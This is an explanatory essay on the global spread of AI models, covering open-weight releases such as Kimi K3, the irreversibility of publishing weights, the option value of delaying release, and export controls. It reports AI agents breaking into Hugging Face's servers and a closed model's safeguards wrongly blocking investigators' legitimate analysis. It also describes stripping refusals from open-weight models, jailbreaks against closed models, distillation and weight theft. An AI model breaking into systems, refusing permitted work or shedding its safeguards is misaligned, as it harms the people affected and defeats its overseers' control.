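# The global spread of AI: whether it can be reversed, and what it does to national power and the world economy

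## What spreads when AI spreads

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines for tasks that otherwise take human thought, such as writing, programming or recognising what a picture shows. The most capable systems today are large general-purpose models, each of which can answer questions, write software and, once an operator connects it to other programs, work through long tasks with little supervision. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the leading models, and people in most of the world can use them in some form. Many writers conclude that AI has spread too far to reverse, and that its spread will reorder military and economic power among countries. "Spread" here can mean that a country obtains a finished model, the skill to make one, the chips to run it on, or only permission to send questions to a model in a foreign data centre.

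### How developers train and run a model

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in text as a series of tokens, each about as long as a short word, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters, which start out random. In training, a computer runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold the patterns of language and fact that improved the predictions. Developers then continue training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behaviour that led to success.

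All this takes compute, meaning both the calculations and the specialised chips that perform them, and the cost varies widely between models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites Stanford University estimates of about $79 million in computing for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. For R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, the corresponding figures are $5.576 million for the underlying base model and roughly $294,000 for the reinforcement learning. The base-model figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, and later analysts have doubted DeepSeek's claims of efficiency, which rest mostly on its own reporting.

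Running a finished model takes further computing. The chips process the user's text, compute one new token, add it to the text and repeat, without changing the weights. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its model card (the technical summary that accompanies a release), *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights. Most of them belong to 896 blocks, or "experts", but the model uses only 16 of these for each token, so about 104 billion weights are active at a time. Each active weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so computing each token takes roughly 208 billion operations.

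The other 2.7 trillion weights still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different experts. Moonshot stores most weights in a four-bit format, half a byte each, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes. Software developer Willison (2026) puts the published files slightly higher, at 1.56 terabytes. They fit on an ordinary external drive, but an ordinary computer can't run the model. That takes a powerful server with several graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

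### Open-weight and closed models

Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a model, so a developer's main decision about a new model is who gets the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them and sells access over the internet, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source", which traditionally implies that code, data and methods are public as well. Most open releases don't meet that standard, including K3, since Moonshot withheld its complete training data and parts of the training process.

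An open-weight model also comes with a licence, which can restrict its use. K3's licence requires a company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it wants to resell the model as a cloud service. The newsletter Interconnected calls that threshold comically low because almost every cloud platform already exceeds it. But a licence restricts only those who choose to follow it or whom a court can compel. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations of Chinese military use of models from Meta, the American owner of Facebook, whose licence forbade it.

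The practical difference between closed and open-weight models is who decides how people use them. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main public library for downloadable models. Hugging Face's investigators wanted to use AI to analyze the attack, but the safeguards on Anthropic's closed Claude models wrongly classified the work as an attack and blocked it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models instead. Attackers can also use open-weight models to avoid refusals.

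The labels "open" and "closed" apply to models rather than companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all offer both closed and open-weight models. Moonshot kept K3 closed for its first eleven days, selling it only through its own platform from 16 July until it released the weights on 27 July.

### What a foreign user gets from K3 and from Claude

A software firm outside the United States and China that wants a leading model can choose K3 or Claude Fable 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. Claude Fable 5 is one of the models Moonshot compared K3 with.

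With K3 the firm gets the weights, so it can copy them, fine-tune them (train them a little further on its own data) and build them into its products. Anthropic's customers never receive Fable's weights.

Moonshot gave away a good deal of its know-how, meaning the ability to make the next model. Its announcement, Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*, lists a technical report on the company's training methods and three pieces of the software behind them: MoonEP, which handles communication among chips that hold different experts; FlashKDA, which speeds up one of the model's core calculations; and AgentEnv, which runs large numbers of isolated practice environments for reinforcement learning. A capable team could learn much from these but could not rebuild K3 with them alone, because it would lack the data and the tacit knowledge that engineers acquire by running such projects and pass on in person.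 Developers with access to a closed model can also copy some of its ability through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. Moonshot had not publicly answered when Digital Trends reported the accusations.

Neither company supplies chips, so the firm must buy them or rent time on someone else's. Even a model's developer can run short. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after K3's debut because demand exceeded its capacity to serve the model, which Taboga takes as proof that frontier-class weights alone are not enough to provide a service. American export rules long covered shipments of chips, and officials had advised that selling computing time fell outside them, since the seller ships nothing to the customer. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced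 AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) describes a rule that would extend the controls to this kind of remote use. The rule was issued on 15 November 2026 and was not yet in force on 18 November.

Access to a model on someone else's machines is the one thing that both companies sell. When K3 was released, Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable. Access is also the easiest of these things to take away. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government was concerned about a method of getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that the method was serious. It had no reliable way to check nationality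 in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. The government lifted the order on 30 June and service returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. If either government had ordered Moonshot to stop serving K3 in August, a firm with its own copy and its own servers could have kept using the model.

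| | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Claude Fable 5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, with a licence limit on large resellers | No |
| Know-how | Partly: technical report and training software, without the full data | No, though distillation may extract some of the model's abilities |
| Chips | No; the user buys or rents them | No; the user needs none |
| Access to a hosted model | Yes, from Moonshot | Yes, until Anthropic or a government withdraws it |

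China's government now treats these things separately as well. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that would cover the weights and source code of the largest models, including those with at least two trillion parameters trained on "important data" (information whose leak could harm national security or the economy, among other things). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) names K3 as a model of that size, though technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) reports the commerce ministry as saying that foreign customers could still use certain AI services through APIs, websites and apps. If the draft becomes law, people outside China might be able to use a successor to K3 only through such services. It is still unsettled how the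 authorities would draw the line. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) remarks that a model is not a physical good like a metal ingot, which makes it harder to say when someone has exported one.

### Having a model and using it

Proliferation is growth in the number of actors who can build or run a model of a given capability. Adoption is what people, firms, armies and governments do with AI. The two often move together, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

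An AI model can be freely available in a country where few firms use AI, as Romania shows. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, its licence let anyone copy and reuse the model, and a Romanian firm could download it as easily as a Danish one. Yet a 2025 survey by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that only about 5 percent of Romanian firms with ten or more employees used AI, compared with about 42 percent in Denmark. The survey counted many kinds of AI, open or closed, so the share of Romanian firms running a downloaded leading model cannot have been higher than 5 percent or so and was probably far lower. Firms in both countries could get the same file, so the difference presumably has other causes, perhaps the staff firms employ, the software they already run and the kind of business they do. Taboga makes the related point that customers in general often buy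 a complete service, with support, security and contractual guarantees, and have little use for model weights alone.

Adoption can also grow faster than proliferation. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, has agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees across 56 countries. This expands adoption without increasing the number of organisations able to run Claude on their own hardware.

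The distinction matters a good deal for the argument about power. Misuse depends mainly on proliferation, since a single group with a copy of a dangerous model may be enough to do harm. Economic gains depend much more on adoption, and governments that cannot match American or Chinese spending on new models are counting on this. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope that using AI across their economies will count for as much as inventing it.

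### Who builds the leading models, and who says the spread cannot be stopped

Private companies do most of the building. Segal compares more than $109 billion of American private investment in AI in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, and names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of innovation. By his count, the United States produced forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. The ranking of the leading models changes every few months. When Moonshot's K3 appeared, it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The index combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. The other main Chinese developers of open-weight models are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

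The best-known argument that nobody can halt the spread of AI comes from inside the industry. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman argued that useful technologies have almost always become cheaper and spread, and that AI and synthetic biology will probably do the same. He considers containment close to impossible but insists that societies must attempt it, and he proposes steps towards it. The same year, Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer published "The AI Power Paradox" in *Foreign Affairs*. They expected AI models to turn up everywhere once released, and they called for new international institutions because a single malign model could do great damage.

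Most of the public debate in 2026 is about whether governments *should* limit the spread, rather than whether they can. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need tools as good as the attackers'. Anthropic did not sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and said the opposite was at least as likely, CBS News reported. China's commerce ministry defended its draft controls as a way to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. That draft and the November US rule on remote access to chips are both based on the premise that a state can still slow at least some of the spread.

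## What "irreversible" means, and the argument for it

A government can try to slow the spread of AI while accepting that some of it is permanent. How much depends on what "irreversible" means. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough. For example, a couple who holiday in Greece one July can never spend that July another way. People who worry about irreversible harm usually mean a large and lasting change. Sunstein suggests that such changes lie on a continuum, depending on the cost of restoring the earlier state. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, adds that some effects fade once people stop sustaining them, while others last until somebody undoes them. AI has both kinds of effect. An outdated model mostly falls out of use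 without anyone withdrawing it, but the file stays on the drives of people who downloaded it until they delete it.

### Three claims of different strength

Someone who calls the spread of AI irreversible may mean any of three things. The weakest claim, persistence, is that a model stays available once its developer has released the weights. A stronger claim, diffusion, is that nearly anyone who wants the abilities of today's leading models will eventually have them, even if the original developers never release anything. The strongest, the no-halt claim, is that no coalition of governments and companies that might realistically form could halt AI development or roll back AI as a whole.

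Evidence for persistence does not establish the no-halt claim. Suppose the United States and China agreed to ban every training run larger than the one that produced Kimi K3, and enforced the ban. Copies of K3 would remain on drives around the world, so persistence would be true, but the two countries would have halted development. The no-halt claim could also be true without persistence. If developers had never published any weights, there would be no public copies, but the same companies could still race one another with closed models.

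Persistence rules out a complete rollback, at least while people have the hardware to run published models. A coalition might stop the next model by controlling new training, but it could not take the world back below the level of the best model already published, because that would require control over every existing copy.

Having a copy of a model is also not enough to keep developing it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for fully open models, says that an organisation building on other people's weights can keep using and fine-tuning the model it has. But to change the mix of training data or try another architecture, it needs materials and recipes that the developer may have withheld, and it may reach a "dead end" when new releases stop.

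Diffusion falls short of the no-halt claim for a different reason, which is that it makes existing capabilities hard to restrict but does not make frontier development equally hard to restrict. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. However expensive a fixed capability is at first, the cost of replicating it drops quickly. Toner writes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later, so she thinks restricting such a capability indefinitely would be ineffective and invasive. Training a frontier model, by contrast, may take hundreds of thousands of leading-edge chips. Toner considers export controls on chips useless against someone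 with eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to reduce the number of players who can build the largest clusters.

The spread of AI depends partly on continued development. Capabilities get cheaper because people keep improving chips and training methods, so a halt broad enough to cover that work would slow the decline in cost.

### The argument in five premises

The full argument that nobody can reverse the spread of AI combines five premises, which support different claims.

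| Premise | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall the copies of a published model | Persistence | Models whose weights stay secret |
| A given capability keeps getting cheaper to build and run | Diffusion | Whether a coalition could stop work at the frontier, which stays expensive |
| People cannot unlearn know-how | Diffusion, and the part of the no-halt claim that concerns rollback | Whether anyone keeps practising the skills |
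| Rivals will not stop | No-halt | Whether an agreement or outside pressure could change what rivals do |
| Societies come to depend on AI | No-halt, mainly as regards rollback | Whether they depend on better models or only on those they already have |

The premise about copies is close to a technical fact. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a downloaded model as impossible to retract, because its developer has no central way to see who uses, changes or passes on the file. Hidden identifying signals may help trace a modified copy to its source, but they don't let the developer recall it.

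The argument also applies to unpublished models, because costs fall and know-how lasts. Even if Anthropic guarded the weights of Claude Fable 5 perfectly, another team could reach the same level later, at lower cost and with the help of published research, so secrecy may delay the spread without preventing it. The two premises don't imply that anyone must build something more capable than Fable.

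Only the premises about rivals and dependence bear directly on a halt, and both are predictions about how people will behave. Even if no company would stop on its own, the same companies might stop under a treaty they can verify. Dependence increases the losses from stopping. A hospital that has reorganised its work around a model, for example, loses more when the model disappears than it would have lost by never adopting it. This is a strong reason to keep existing systems running, but a weaker reason to train new ones.

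The premises also reinforce one another. As costs fall, more actors can build a given capability, and any of them might refuse to join an agreement to keep it scarce, or join and cheat. Such an agreement therefore needs more members every year and becomes harder to maintain, even if an agreement among the few companies and states able to train the next frontier model could still stop that model.

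### Three hard cases

If a university downloads K3 but cannot afford a server to run it, persistence holds, because nobody can take the file back remotely. Diffusion has not happened yet, because the university cannot use the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Daniel Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of open-weight release, makes the same distinction. For a release as demanding as K3, it treats effective access as beginning only when a user has both the weights and the complements, such as computing power. Cutting off the supply of chips could therefore delay or reverse the *use* of a published model, but the university would still have the file and could start using it whenever hardware became cheap enough.

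Access to a closed, hosted model is reversible because its developer can switch it off worldwide, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The shutdown does not count against the persistence claim, which concerns only released weights. It does not count against the diffusion claim either, because other developers could still work towards the same capability, and any model already distilled from Fable would have kept working. The government order behind the shutdown is weak evidence against the no-halt claim, because it was brief and covered access to two models rather than AI research.

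The third case is a published training method whose authors retire. Their paper remains available, but their tacit knowledge may be lost if nobody else has practised the method. The claim that "People cannot unlearn know-how" is therefore true of written information but doubtful for skill, which fades unless people use it. The loss would probably only cause a delay, because a later team that has the paper and knows the method once worked would start well ahead of where the original authors began.

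### The value of waiting

Economists have studied how much extra caution an irreversible choice deserves, beginning with the destruction of landscapes. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or clear-cut, without yet knowing how valuable each use would prove. They could still log a preserved forest later, but they could not restore it after logging. Arrow and Fisher concluded that planners should lower their estimate of logging's expected benefits to account for the options it destroys. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a ring road that threatened public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible course too often, even if they are not risk-averse.

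Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a compact version with two periods. Applied to a model release, let R be the value of releasing later and N the value of never releasing, both uncertain today. E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. A developer who will learn the true values before deciding can pick the better course in each case, and so expects E[max(R, N)]. A developer who will learn nothing has to pick the course with the better average, and gets max(E[R], E[N]). The option value is the difference:

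E[max(R, N)] − max(E[R], E[N])

It is never negative, because a developer with more information can always ignore it and choose as before.

In a hypothetical example, a new open-weight model has a 0.8 probability of being safe and a 0.2 probability of being dangerous. Releasing it is worth +10 if it is safe and −30 if it is dangerous. Never releasing it is worth 0.

- Releasing now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. A developer who had to choose between now and never should release.
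- Suppose the developer can wait and learn which kind of model it has, and that the delay costs 3 if the model is safe. It then releases only a safe model, so waiting is worth 0.8 × (10 − 3) + 0.2 × 0 = 5.6.
- Suppose instead that the developer could recall a dangerous model after release, at a total loss of only 5. Releasing now would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, and waiting would be a mistake.

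Waiting is worth 3.6 more than an irreversible release, even though that release has a positive expected value. Waiting gives up 2.4 on average but avoids an average loss of 6. This matches the rule in Bernanke (1980), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, that committing makes sense only when deferring would lose more than the information is worth. In Fisher's formula, the option value here is the full 5.6 that waiting is worth, because a developer who waited and learned nothing would do best never to release, which has a value of 0.

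The example also shows why the size of the loss after a recall matters more than whether a release is labeled reversible. With the probability of danger fixed at 0.2, releasing now is better if a recall would keep the loss below 12, and waiting is better if the loss would be higher.

Waiting has this value only if the developer learns something while waiting. The example assumes a perfect test. If the test never flagged a safe model but missed some dangerous ones, waiting would beat immediate release only if the test caught more than 40 percent of the dangerous ones. Some dangers may appear only after release. The economist Christophe Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the case for waiting can vanish when only the irreversible step produces information, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. A developer can sometimes avoid this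 problem by first offering a model through its own servers, as Moonshot did with K3. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses a similar choice for companies that adopt AI, which can learn things from a limited pilot that they would not learn by waiting, and can still postpone the larger commitment.

Waiting can also do permanent damage. Sunstein notes that environmental decisions often involve irreversible losses on both sides, since money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered either. With AI, people whom a medical use of the model would have saved might die during a delay. In the example, the loss from delay would have to rise from 3 to more than 7.5 for immediate release to be the better choice.

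### If others release anyway

One objection is that a developer controls only its own model, so waiting helps less the more likely a rival is to release an equivalent one. If a rival is certain to publish such a model at once, with the same benefits and dangers, the expected value to the world is 2 whether or not the cautious developer waits. If the chance of such a release is one half, waiting is worth 3.8, midway between 2 and 5.6. The cautious developer may also lose customers while it waits, which these figures don't include.

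This objection holds only if rivals will not stop. According to earlier work cited in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a real option requires a credible right to act later. A single developer has that right over its own weights but not over the capability. If developers could all bind themselves to the same delay, and together controlled every route to the capability, they would recover the full 5.6.

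Commey extends the objection by arguing that withholding a model could delay defenders more than attackers. A well-funded attacker may steal the weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign release, while the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software have few such options. A developer could give selected defenders early access, but they need time to use it. In Commey's example, defenders take an average of two years to deploy protection and attackers take an average of three months to find a substitute. Even with a one-year head start, the defenders have only about an 11 percent chance of finishing first.

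Releasing a model may be the worse choice even if a hostile state already has an equivalent one. Withholding it would not change that state's capability, but releasing it would equip opportunistic attackers who would not have found a substitute. Commey separately counts the expected loss from copies that nobody can recall. Keeping the model under the developer's control came out best in 18.3 percent of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. That share fell to 7.7 percent with a narrower range of assumptions and rose to 32.3 percent with a wider one. Commey warns against reading these shares as probabilities because the inputs are illustrative, not measured.

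## Why released model weights cannot be recalled

Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on Hugging Face on 27 July 2026. When Willison wrote about the release that day, seven providers were selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to companies hosting models. At least one Hugging Face user reposted the files and model card, and Unsloth, which makes tools for running models locally, published compressed versions. People who download K3 for their own use don't have to tell anyone.

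If Moonshot or a government wanted to withdraw K3, Hugging Face could delete Moonshot's page, the reposted copies and any derivative that names K3 as its parent. Courts could order hosting companies in their jurisdiction to stop serving the model. K3 would then be harder to find, and newcomers would have fewer trustworthy places to get it, but copies on private drives would remain. Modified versions are also hard to police. A platform can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, but changing a single weight changes the hash. Anyone who still has the files can also share them, since a one-gigabit connection can transfer all 1.56 terabytes in about three and a half hours.

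At least eight jurisdictions have restricted hosted AI services, yet companies have kept running the models' weights on their own machines while forbidding staff to use the hosted versions. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026) takes this finding from a report by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser.

### How many copies there are

Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of open-weight models. *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (王, 2026) reports the download figures below, which come from an August 2026 Hugging Face report. Constellation Research quotes the same report on derivatives, which are models that other people make by fine-tuning, compressing or otherwise changing an original.

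| Developer | Downloads from Hugging Face in 2026 | Derivatives on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | about 2,045 million | 151,448 |
| Google | about 418 million | 82,506 |
| Meta | about 227 million | about 58,000 |

The Meta derivative figure is calculated from the report's statement that Qwen has 2.6 times as many. Developers added 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. Many derivatives have derivatives of their own. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that 7 percent of downloads went to models at least two steps removed from an original.

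Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that the 3 billion downloads took place over six months, while 王 calls the figure a cumulative total. It also seems to include downloads from other platforms, so it isn't directly comparable with the Hugging Face figures for Google and Meta.

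These numbers don't measure how many copies exist, because Hugging Face records requests for certain files, and one user or automated program can make many of them, as Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains. Among models of known size, small ones with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 percent of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for only 1 percent, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. The same article reports that 85.6 percent of the nearly three million public models on the site have been downloaded fewer than 200 times.

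Some of those obscure models could vanish if Hugging Face deleted them and nobody had kept the files. K3 is very unlikely to disappear this way, because hosting companies earn money from their copies. Even a single intact copy would be enough to spread the model again, if its owner were willing to share it.

### What it takes to run a large model

The published weights of Moonshot AI's K3 take up 1.56 terabytes. Only the experts' weights use a four-bit format, and the rest take sixteen bits each, according to Unsloth's guide to running the model. If all the weights used four bits, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and fill ten chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's H200. The published files need twelve such chips, and every conversation in progress takes more memory. Since these chips usually come eight to a server, a buyer would need two servers.

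Users discussing hardware on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page put the price of 22 older H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes each, at $550,000 to $660,000. One of them suggested linking sixteen of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers for about $100,000, though nobody in the discussion had yet run K3 that way. These estimates are rough, and the users corrected one another's arithmetic several times. At these prices, a university department, a mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could probably afford to run K3 for a few people, but very few individuals could. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for serving the public.

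Few buyers would save money this way. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, $100,000 pays for about 6.7 billion tokens, not counting the charge for input. The main reason to own the hardware is that no one else can cut off access or see the questions.

Compression lowers the cost of using a model by storing each weight less precisely. Unsloth checked how often each of its compressed versions ranked the same next token first as the original did.

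| Version of K3 | File size | Memory needed | Chips of 141 GB | Same first choice as original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1,560 GB | 1,600 GB | 12 | – |
| About two bits per weight | 861 GB | 880 GB | 7 | 90.4% |
| About one bit per weight | 594 GB | 610 GB | 5 | 78.9% |

A different first choice of token isn't necessarily a mistake, because a sentence can often continue in several good ways. But the smallest version's first choice differs from the original's for about one token in five, and these differences may add up on a long task. Unsloth ran this version on four of Nvidia's newer B200 chips at 36 tokens a second, faster than most people read. Someone with that much memory could instead run Moonshot's older K2.6 with no loss, since its files take 610 gigabytes, according to Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6*.

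Much smaller models run on ordinary devices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without a signal. In practice, anyone who has the file for a model that small can use it. Having K3's file is still far from enough to run it, but that will become less of a barrier as hardware gets cheaper.

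### Safeguards on a downloaded model

Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a weapon. A company that hosts its own model can add other protections, like screening questions and answers or closing suspicious accounts. CBS News reports that in 2026 Anthropic banned people who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Once somebody runs a model on their own hardware, the developer can no longer see what they ask. The trained refusals remain, but they are part of the weights, which the person running the model can change.

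The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist prompts meant to overcome its refusals somewhat better than other Chinese open-weight models did. But CAISI noted that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well it does on such tests.

Many people have removed the safeguards from open-weight models. CBS News reports that a search of Hugging Face for "abliterated", the usual word for models stripped of their refusals, returns more than 8,000 results. Hundreds of these derive from gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. To prepare for such changes, OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks before the release. It published the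 model only after concluding that even this version was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. An earlier report by Özcan and colleagues cites research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning damaged a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the change.

Some released models have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Another nonprofit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can repair the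 model that all their customers use, whereas Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, can repair only its own service and future releases, not the copies people have already downloaded.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering and to make a trained model "unlearn" dangerous facts. Özcan and colleagues consider it too early to dismiss these methods, but they report that critics find the methods either damage useful abilities or fail under attack.

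Another approach is to keep dangerous facts out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) removed documents relevant to biological weapons from the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering did no measurable harm to the models' other abilities. The researchers then attacked the models by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after training.

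Filtering probably works better than trained refusals because a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, which an attacker can recover by removing the refusal. With a filtered model, the attacker has to supply the knowledge. The method's main weakness is that the model can still use what it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. Filtering therefore offers less protection against someone who already has the right documents and wants help understanding them.

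The result also may not extend to much larger models. K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and a model that large might work out some of the missing facts from general biology. Hacking knowledge would be harder to filter out, since a model needs much of the same knowledge to write good programs as to find flaws in them. Filtering also can't remove knowledge from models that have already been published.

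Some companies now offer safeguards as separate programs. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A bank could use it to stop customers from misusing the bank's chatbot. But someone who wants to misuse a model on their own machine can run that model without Shieldstral.

### How closed models leak

A developer can lose control of a closed model if somebody steals the weights. The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) identified 38 kinds of attack that could be used to steal them, including bribing employees and tampering with suppliers' equipment. Weights can also leak without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with researchers who had applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum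 4chan. Meta had some copies removed, but others kept circulating.

If a criminal steals a model's weights and publishes them, the model is in the same position as K3. An intelligence service would more likely keep the stolen weights secret, so one more state would have the model and no one else's access would change.

Distillation needs only a closed model's answers, not its weights. The developer can limit distillation by watching for unusual traffic and closing accounts, but it cannot recall answers it has already sent, just as Moonshot cannot recall K3.

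The best-known accusations of 2026 concern distillation. According to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, Anthropic accused Moonshot in February of using 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to train its Kimi models. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025. Govrin, who runs an AI company, doesn't give either Chinese firm's side. When Digital Trends reported the White House's later accusation about Claude Fable 5, Moonshot had not publicly responded to it.

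K3's high scores are weak evidence of copying, though Govrin treats them as a telltale sign. Firms that read the same research and train on similar data would probably reach similar results without copying, and Govrin himself says that shared research is making models converge. Logs linking the accounts to Moonshot would be much stronger evidence.

Even if the charge is true, Moonshot did not necessarily copy Claude wholesale. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long, 3.4 million exchanges would yield about 6.8 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used to train a large model. That much material could improve particular skills, such as programming, but Moonshot would still have had to build the underlying model. At Fable's price of $50 per million output tokens, the answers would have cost about $340,000. Distillation on that scale is therefore cheap, but it is of little use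 to a company that doesn't already have a capable model.

### Whether old models stay dangerous

Permanent copies might matter less than they seem to, because models go out of date. This is a good argument in cybersecurity, where an old model's ability to exploit a flaw becomes useless once the software maker has fixed it and customers have installed the fix. Defenders with newer models can also find many flaws before attackers do. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, The Next Web reports. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. Old models therefore remain useful to attackers against the many organisations that are slow to install fixes.

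An old model can also become more useful after its release, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them on new data or connect the model to better tools. *Deep Ignorance* found, for example, that even models that lacked dangerous knowledge could use it when somebody provided it. But an attacker with access to a newer and better open-weight model has little reason to use an old one. Old models would matter most if governments managed to stop new releases, because nothing better would then be available to download.

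Biological dangers last longer than digital ones because no company can patch the human immune system, so instructions for producing a dangerous virus could remain useful for decades. It is less clear how much today's models would help someone produce one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but that measures only its willingness to answer, and an amateur would still need materials and laboratory skill. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as proof of safety.

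Defences against biological attack can improve even though the instructions don't expire. Özcan and colleagues propose stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which somebody following a model's advice might need to buy. Screening would work equally well whether the advice came from K3, a stolen copy of a closed model or a textbook, but it protects only against attackers who have to order from a supplier that screens.

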